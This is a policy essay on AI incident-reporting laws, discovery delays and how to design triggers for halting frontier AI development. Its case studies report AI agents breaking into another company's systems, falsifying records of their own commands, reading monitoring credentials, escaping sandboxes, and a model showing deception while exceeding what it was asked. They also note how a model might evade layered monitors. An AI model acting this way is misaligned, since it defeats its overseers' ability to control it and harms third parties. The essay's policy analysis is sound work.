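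California law also probably did not require a report on the January break-in. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found no sign that the model had tried to hide what it did. The law is more likely to have covered the Hugging Face attack, because some agents falsified records of their own commands, and on July 19 agents read credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. The exception for tests might not apply, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking rather than their honesty. The company would still have to decide whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

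The EU's five-day rule fits both incidents better, if the breaches were serious and the AI Act applies to tests like these.

If the rules had covered precursors, and the reporting period had started when OpenAI's staff received the alert on June 27, New York's deadline would have fallen on June 30 and the EU's on July 2, both more than a week before the attack. California's would have fallen on July 12, the day after the attack began. The length of the deadline therefore matters most for early warnings, which these rules either don't cover or let developers report slowly.

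A law can also try to shorten the time before discovery. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reports the Commission's view that signs of a coming incident are often scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a company learns of the incident. The Commission therefore wants companies to track relevant information continuously. The Code also directs them to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases.

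That search would not have uncovered Anthropic's January break-in, because no outsider had reported it. Finding a report isn't enough either. OpenAI read about the Hugging Face intrusion within a day of its disclosure, but contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. Live monitoring of tests would have helped more in both cases. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents, but let them choose the method.

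### What regulators cannot see

Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper identified three gaps in these laws in January 2026, before anyone outside the companies knew of such break-ins. They argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that lawmakers borrowed their approach from product regulation, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it and that the risks begin with the sale.

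The first gap is that it is unclear which internal systems the laws cover. Both state laws require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to how many people use the model, how long they use it or how much the company relies on the results. Only a few of OpenAI's staff used the research prototype that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, so the company could have argued that this use was not extensive.

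The second is that companies assess their models at fixed times while the models keep changing. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools throughout February. Each change may be too small to require a new assessment, even though together the changes make the system much more capable. The EU's Code is better because it ties new assessments to material changes in a model's abilities, but the company decides which changes are material.

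The third gap is that regulators cannot see which internal systems exist. Users, researchers and journalists notice problems with a public model whether or not the company reports them, but an internal model has no such audience. Regulators may have the power to demand information, but they need to know what to ask for and from whom. New York will learn from its disclosure statements which companies build frontier models, but not which models those companies are running.

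The Hugging Face attack is a partial exception, because an outsider noticed something an internal model did. But Hugging Face could see only that someone had broken in. Kwon and Casper's more general point, that incident reports reveal failures but not the events leading up to them, fits this case well. OpenAI had nine weeks of early signs, but the incident rules did not entitle any authority to hear about them.

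SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring regular reports, which are due even if a company has failed to notice an incident. Every three months, or on another schedule of its choosing, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. In New York, a developer will need the state's agreement to use a different schedule.

For example, California could have learned about Claude Mythos Preview from a summary at the end of March 2026, a week before Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic's staff had been using it since February 24. A summary at the end of June, eleven days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, could have mentioned the message board that OpenAI's staff had noticed in May.

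The law requires only a summary of risk assessments, not a list of troubling events, so the summary might well have left out the message board, which the leaders who handled incidents at OpenAI did not yet know about. A summary also could not have mentioned the January break-in, because Anthropic had not found it. Kwon and Casper add that the state does not receive the underlying test results and has no independent way to check a company's conclusions.

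The frontier gains 14 index points a year at the current pace, or about 3.5 every three months, so a regulator who relied on the last summary could be almost two record-setting models behind.

California may also learn of incidents early from developers' employees. Unlike the RAISE Act, SB 53 protects employees who report concerns if their work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. An employee who saw agents taking over a server could in principle warn the state before management had decided what the event meant.

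In the EU, regulators learn most about a model when it goes on sale. The company's Model Report must then describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how more advanced models may differ. This could give the AI Office some warning of a successor. But a company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days after release if it provides an interim one, and models it uses only internally may not need a Model Report. For those models, Kwon and Casper write, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

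### The European Commission's inquiries

The July incidents are the first test of the EU's enforcement powers. On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, revealed the requests at a summit in Dublin and said they concerned security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent them after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

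Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the AI Office could open formal proceedings that month, although the decision might slip into January. Two days later, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

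A regulator's response can be the slowest stage of the delay, even when the regulator has the legal power to act. By the time of Bloomberg's report, 146 days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The Commission could not use its enforcement powers until August 2, three weeks after the attack, which explains part of the wait. But more than four months after gaining those powers, it had not opened a formal case or restricted a model.

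One reason for caution may be that the AI Act might not apply. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disagree about what the Act covers. It excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. It also excludes systems built and used only for scientific research. Both companies could argue that these exclusions cover their incidents, which happened during tests.

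Kwon and Casper read the exclusions narrowly, arguing that using a model to speed up commercial development is not purely scientific research. They also cite a passage in the Act's preamble under which a general-purpose model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On this reading, the Act would cover most models that staff use for everyday work, even if customers never get them.

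This reading fits some of the models better than others. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol when Sol's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so the exclusion for testing before release is hard to apply to that model. OpenAI has a better argument for excluding the prototype, which it built for research and never meant to sell. The early version of Opus 4.6 was still in testing in January and may be the hardest case for the Commission. If the exclusions cover such tests, the Code's promise of incident reports throughout a model's life will have little effect before release, when a halt could do the most good.

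### Bills in Washington

No federal law sets a comparable deadline. After the Hugging Face attack, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence, but a ban would not by itself reveal incidents sooner.

An older proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights from developers, which is far more than either state receives. But as Kwon and Casper explain, officials would first need to know which companies to ask, and the bill's ban on releasing a model without complying applies only once the model leaves its developer's custody. The ban would not have stopped OpenAI from using its research prototype.

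A federal reporting rule could eventually replace the state deadlines. Both state laws let a developer follow a designated federal standard instead if that standard's reporting requirements are at least roughly as strict. New York would still require developers to send the state copies of their reports at the same time as they send them to the federal government.

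## How can a trigger be designed to allow for the delay?

The people who write a rule can choose a trigger that comes before serious harm, shorten the stages that follow the trigger, slow the frontier's growth, or make the halt cover more models, although nobody can choose the margin between the harmful model and the critical one. AI companies and researchers have proposed or tried all four. Each has drawbacks even when there is no danger, because a rule that doesn't wait for proof will sometimes stop work unnecessarily.

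### Acting on precursors

A rule that responds to precursors removes the wait for serious harm, but its authors have to decide in advance which nearly harmless events count. The most detailed attempt concerns a related decision, when an incident in one country should bring in others. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, propose eight criteria for officials to check in order. They amount to these questions:

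1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is the incident within scope? (Military use, for example, is not.)
3. Did it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, or a developer losing control of a model?
4. Should officials assess it alone or together with related incidents?
5. How severe is the harm, on a five-level scale?
6. Do countries need to cooperate to stop it from spreading?
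7. Does any irreversible harm reach beyond the country where it happened?
8. If there was no harm, did the near miss reveal a poorly controlled risk that other developers or countries also face?

A yes to the third question leads to immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm, but a yes to the eighth leads only to an alert.

On a strict reading, OpenAI's agents met the third criterion by May 26, when some of them had got onto the internet against the company's wishes. That was 46 days before they entered Hugging Face's systems. A more cautious official might have waited until late June, when agents took control of a server, which was still two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion.

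The main difficulty is that somebody has to have the right information and recognise it. Gomez and Machado found that some harms, such as influence campaigns run by governments, had left no trace in any AI company's systems, and that only intelligence services and journalists had noticed them. They also warn that officials can't apply vague legal tests under time pressure. The EU's definition of a serious incident, for example, includes a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. They recommend rehearsing with real cases and agreeing on measurable substitutes for such tests before an incident happens.

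Nuclear regulators have worked with precursors for much longer. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators regained control. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and part of the reactor's core melted. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run an Accident Sequence Precursor programme to catch such warnings. For each event, its analysts identify which safety systems failed and calculate how likely core damage was, given those failures. They call the event a precursor if the probability was at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand.

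AI has no equivalent of this calculation. Nuclear engineers know which combinations of failed pumps and valves lead to a meltdown, but in May nobody could have worked out the chance that an agents' message board would lead to an attack on another company. An AI regulator would have to rank precursors by judgement.

The nuclear programme is also slower than its name suggests. In March 2002, workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor. The commission published its estimate of the risk, about six in a thousand, in September 2004, six months after it let the plant restart. It uses the programme mainly to learn which weaknesses matter across all plants, and relies on other powers to shut a plant down. An AI version might likewise be most useful for deciding which kinds of event should trigger a halt in future.

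Precursors are also common. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents in its internal use of Claude Mythos Preview alone. A rule that stopped all frontier training after each such event would stop it for much of the year, so a workable rule would have to restrict training less after a minor event than after a serious one.

### Acting on a capability threshold, with a buffer

A capability threshold can trigger a halt before a model has done any harm, but companies can't test a model continuously, and its abilities grow between tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, allowed for this growth by tracking "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic committed to test for dangerous abilities whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, even in the middle of a training run, and every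 three months to catch improvements from other sources. It aimed to set its test thresholds low enough to leave a sixfold margin of effective compute before a model reached those abilities.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the alarm is set at 100. A model with 99 units passes. The next test comes at 396 units at the latest, and the alarm goes off while the model is well below 600. The scheme works because the buffer is larger than the gap between tests. It fails if a dangerous ability arrives with less compute than expected, or if the model hides the ability during the test.

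Anthropic's current policy relies more on periodic risk reports, and the company recently applied one of its thresholds to models that didn't exist yet. The threshold concerns AI research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. In a securities filing of November 10, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that this model probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card covers a single model while the filing is about where the research is heading.

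A forecast gives a company the longest possible buffer, because it can trigger a halt before anyone has trained the dangerous model. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast, and it won't slow development unless the policy requires a halt in response.

OpenAI used a lower standard of proof for Astra in August, acting once it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Confirmation came on September 1, so OpenAI acted 25 days earlier than if it had waited. At the recent pace, the frontier rises about one point on Epoch AI's index in that time, compared with an average step of about two points between record-setting models. The lower standard will sometimes lead a company to restrict a model that turns out to be harmless. That didn't happen with Astra, but one case can't show how often it would.

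OpenAI's next decision concerned a model's behaviour more than its abilities. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception in tests, and that it went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

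This is close to the ideal case for a trigger based on tests. Nobody had to suffer harm, report it or trace it, and the company stopped the release before the public had the model. But OpenAI stopped only a release. By November 22, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was publishing data on GPT-6.2 Astra and another model that OpenAI had not released, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. Shelving one model delayed the public's access to its successor by weeks at most.

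A company that stops by itself also gives its competitors time to catch up. *Coordinated Pausing*, the proposal under which rivals pause related work when one company's model fails a set of tests, deals with this in advance. After everyone has paused, the developers analyse the dangerous ability and put precautions in place, and they resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions:

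| Version | Who decides that companies pause | What holds them to it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company | Public pressure |
| Agreement | The companies, collectively and in advance | The agreement |
| Shared auditor | One auditor that tests several companies' models | Contracts with the auditor |
| Law | The government | Legal penalties |

The last three versions would shorten the final stage of the delay, because companies would not have to negotiate after a dangerous discovery. The idea had early support. In a survey of 51 experts that *Coordinated Pausing* cites, 93% thought companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities.

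Antitrust law is the main legal obstacle to companies agreeing to pause together. Competition authorities exist partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and a joint pause might count as that. A legal requirement to pause avoids the problem, but a legislature has to pass it. The leading company's tests are also the most likely to find something new, but that company loses the most by reporting what it finds, because a general pause benefits the companies behind it.

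### What a threshold can measure

In November, Pachocki proposed that companies use pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text, to set common limits. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. Loss is an attractive trigger because companies know it very early. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A limit on loss could therefore take effect before reinforcement learning begins, when the model has not yet tried any task on a real computer.

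According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan nevertheless sees three problems with using loss as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of ability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

The second problem is that a company could cheat by changing its training so that the loss looked worse, at almost no cost and without making the model weaker. The third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

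Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring may matter most for a halt triggered by harm, because a rule could use it to determine when companies must stop relying on incidents as a warning.

Anthropic had proposed other measures in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The last measure would show shifts like the one after OpenAI restricted Astra, when computing power moved to other models. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company to verify such figures and report incidents. Without these evaluators, a regulator deciding whether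 to halt a company's development would have to rely on that company's own figures.

### Halting more than the harmful model

If a halt covers only the model that did the harm, a company can go on using and training more capable ones. *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, defines "pacing" as controlling when AIs above a specified level of ability are developed. A halt based on this idea would stop all work on models at least as capable as the one that did the harm, whether companies had released them, were using them internally or were still training them.

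A halt that applies only to public models could leave a developer free to use stronger unreleased ones. The Anthropic charts that Kaplan published in December include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. If Fable 5.2 caused serious harm and triggered such a halt, Anthropic's staff could still use at least one better model to develop the next.

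The legal definition of a frontier model could also exclude important models. The state laws in California and New York apply only above 10^26 training operations. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that, sometimes far less, including models that advanced the frontier. A halt that used the states' definition might not apply to them. The legislative framework Anthropic supports would set the threshold at 10^25, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. As training becomes more efficient, that threshold will eventually become too high as well. A definition based on ability would last longer but would depend on tests.

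A wide halt stops useful work along with dangerous work. Researchers need capable models to study misbehaviour, and defenders need them to repair software. When OpenAI restricted its research environments in August, it said it moved safety and alignment work to the more secure ones first. A general halt could make a similar exception, but a company might then describe much of its ordinary research as safety work.

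A stronger objection is that the fault may be specific to one model or one badly built test environment. Anthropic's first explanation for its break-ins was mainly of that kind and was partly right, but investigators took six weeks to reach the better diagnosis. A halt could start broad and become narrower as investigators clear particular models. Companies would then bear the burden of uncertainty at first, and it would shrink as they produced evidence.

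### Finding the harm sooner

Discovery took most of the time in Anthropic's case, and it is the stage companies can shorten most without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI introduced a layered monitoring system after the Hugging Face attack. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

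OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Under this rule, uncertainty is now a reason to stop a test. On June 27, by contrast, staff responded to an alert, were not convinced that the test was dangerous and let it continue for another week. If the system works as intended, a pause comes about an hour after the first suspicious sign.

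The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that outside experts estimated the computing power used to investigate the hack had cost between $4 million and $15 million. At that rate, monitoring $75 million of work would cost OpenAI $15 million, so prevention probably costs more than investigation. The comparison leaves out the damage to Hugging Face and the cost of two weeks without reinforcement learning.

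Rivals do not have to spend this much compute on monitoring. When OpenAI announced its figures in August, Anthropic responded that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic admitted that its own monitoring had left out many of its evaluations. A company that has just had an incident is likely to do more monitoring than a company that has not yet found its own, so a legal requirement would increase monitoring most at the second company.

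The 30 minutes start only when the monitor flags something. Anthropic's system for reviewing its agents' work, which also read what the model wrote, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during its break-in. OpenAI's first layer may be harder to evade because it doesn't depend on the model's written claims, but if a model did evade it, the 30 minutes would never start.

A second way to find harm sooner is to require companies to search their records whenever a competitor reports an incident. Anthropic did this voluntarily after OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, and found three break-ins within a day of starting. If the law had required every frontier developer to complete such a search within a week, the public could have known by July 28 whether other developers had the same problem.

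Anthropic's first search missed the January break-in because it left out a set of transcripts, so the law would have to define which records a company must search and how long it must keep them. Otherwise, a company could most easily avoid finding incidents by keeping fewer records. A required search would also come too late for the company whose incident started it, and it would rely on that company to report honestly, knowing that its report would create work for the other companies.

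### Stopping first and reviewing afterwards

A full investigation may take longer than all the other parts of the delay combined. Instead of waiting for one, a regulator could order a provisional stop on reasonable suspicion, for a fixed period, and investigate whether the model caused the harm while the stop is in force. It would then either justify the stop or lift it.

The US government has already come close to this. In June 2026, export controls led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the administration acted with few rules and little transparency. The episode shows that a government can stop access to a model quickly. It also illustrates the main objection,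 that officials could use such a power for reasons unrelated to safety if no law limits it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would give a government agency the power to block or withdraw models, and cites the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as an example, The Decoder reported. But after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second crashed on March 10, 2019, and three days later the FAA grounded the American fleet for what became 20 months. The agency already had the legal power to ground the aircraft after the first crash, and a provisional stop then would have prevented the second. A withdrawn AI model, unlike a grounded aircraft, might also still help to design its successor.

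No agency yet has the means to verify that every frontier company has stopped. On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies drew attention to this in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In the statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they warn that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

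The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down at once, and they named no trigger for a halt. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they don't want a pause but want the option of one. They asked for ways to verify a halt, which could take months or years to build. A government that builds them before there is an incident would shorten the last stage of the delay. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's wording, according to Axios.

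Others wanted the companies to go further without waiting for Washington. In a September letter, the New York State Assembly (2026) urged frontier companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, with independent verification, because AI will probably advance faster than governments can act. The same month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

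Dario Amodei's November sequel turned this into principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five, including evaluators inside the companies with access like an employee's and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A speed limit doesn't change the delay, but it reduces how far the frontier moves during it.

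Lifland (2026) objects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this would gain too little time. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might build advanced AI first. If Lifland is right, the conditions for resuming development matter more than the design of the trigger.

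### False alarms and late action

An unnecessary pause wastes money and delays useful products, while a late halt might fail to prevent irreversible harm. If a late halt would be a thousand times as bad as an unnecessary pause, pausing makes sense whenever the chance that the danger is real is above about one in a thousand. Applied literally, that threshold would mean stopping after almost every alert.

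The calculation leaves out how repeated false alarms affect the people who have to respond. Staff who have stopped ten harmless runs will investigate the eleventh alert less carefully, and companies will lobby against a regulator who shuts them down without good reason. The best answer is to limit the disruption each false alarm causes. An unexplained alert could stop one training run for a few hours. An escape from a sandbox could stop every model from the same family for a week or two. Only serious harm, a crossed threshold or several related incidents would stop all frontier development.

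In the 2026 cases that became public, nearly all the mistakes were in acting too late. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after a genuine alert, and Anthropic let staff use versions of Mythos Preview that passed a 24-hour review and then misbehaved. The one prominent warning that a company acted on before it was certain, about Astra's hacking abilities, turned out to be correct. Companies have less reason to publish their false alarms, so the public record probably understates the downsides of caution. Still, it contains little evidence that AI companies already stop too readily.

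### What harm can show that tests cannot

A trigger based on tests is faster, but it covers only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below its "Critical" level for hacking, but the attack on Hugging Face led outside experts to suspect that the company's models had already reached it. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported this on July 25, thirteen days before OpenAI announced its finding about Astra. The attack involved hundreds of cooperating agents, tasks that nobody could solve and a network less isolated than OpenAI believed, a combination that no standard test of a single model would have included.

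Incidents also make tests better. OpenAI built tests from its long-running model's failures and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in real use. A company that relied only on tests could not improve them this way, so its thresholds would gradually fall behind the current dangers.

An incident also shows how long the delay is. Before July, a regulator could only have guessed how long a break-in by an AI model would go unnoticed. Hugging Face noticed within days, while Anthropic took up to seven months. Regulators need these numbers to write a rule that allows for the delay, and tests of a model's abilities can't provide them.

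These are good reasons to keep a halt triggered by harm as a backup to thresholds and precursors. It catches what they miss, as long as the frontier is still far enough below the critical model for a late halt to work.

### A rule with numbers

An invented rule shows how far below is far enough. Suppose a regulator guesses that the critical model will score 200 on Epoch AI's index. No evidence supports this number, which only makes the arithmetic easy. The rule has two parts:

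- Below a certain score, companies may train freely, but a serious incident halts all frontier training and internal use.
- At that score, everything stops whether or not there has been an incident, until the companies can show that their safeguards are adequate.

The threshold should be the highest score at which a halt triggered by harm would still come in time. The regulator starts from a score of 200 and subtracts the growth expected during the delay, then another 6 points in case a single model makes a large jump, as o1-mini did in 2024.

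If the harm happens inside a company on the day training ends, the first two stages take no time. If discovery, attribution and the decision then take one month each, the total delay is three months. At 20 points a year, the frontier would gain 5 points in that time, so the threshold would be 200 − 5 − 6 = 189. The best public model, Fable 5.2, scores 174, so the frontier would reach the threshold in nine months.

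If discovery takes six months instead of one, the delay is eight months, and the frontier gains 13.3 points in that time. The threshold falls to 180.7, and the frontier reaches it in four months. The table repeats this calculation for slower and faster growth.

| Growth per year | Threshold if discovery takes 1 month | Time until the frontier reaches it | Threshold if discovery takes 6 months | Time until the frontier reaches it |
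|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 190.5 | 14 months | 184.7 | 9 months |
| 20 points | 189 | 9 months | 180.7 | 4 months |
| 28 points | 187 | 5½ months | 175.3 | 17 days |

Every extra month a company takes to discover an incident brings the compulsory stop forward by a month, whatever the growth rate. Companies would therefore have a reason to improve their monitoring, because finding incidents faster would let them train for longer before the threshold applied. They would also have a reason to exaggerate how fast they find incidents, so the regulator should use delays measured in real incidents or surprise exercises.

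Slower growth can make up for slow discovery. If a speed limit halved growth from 20 points a year to 10, the threshold for a six-month discovery time would be 187.3, almost as high as the 189 for fast discovery without the limit.

The growth rate needs regular review. Anthropic's frontier rose by about 13.6 points a year on its own version of the index up to Claude Opus 4.6, according to a system card passage quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*. Growth may have doubled since. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration to April 2024. A regulator who had set the allowance for growth just before then would have made it about half as large as needed.

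The guess about the critical model's score matters even more. If the model scores 190 instead of 200, every threshold in the table falls by 10 points. With growth of 20 points a year and six months to discovery, the threshold would be 170.7, which Fable 5.2 has already passed. With one month to discovery, it would be 179, and Anthropic's unreleased November model may be near or above that.
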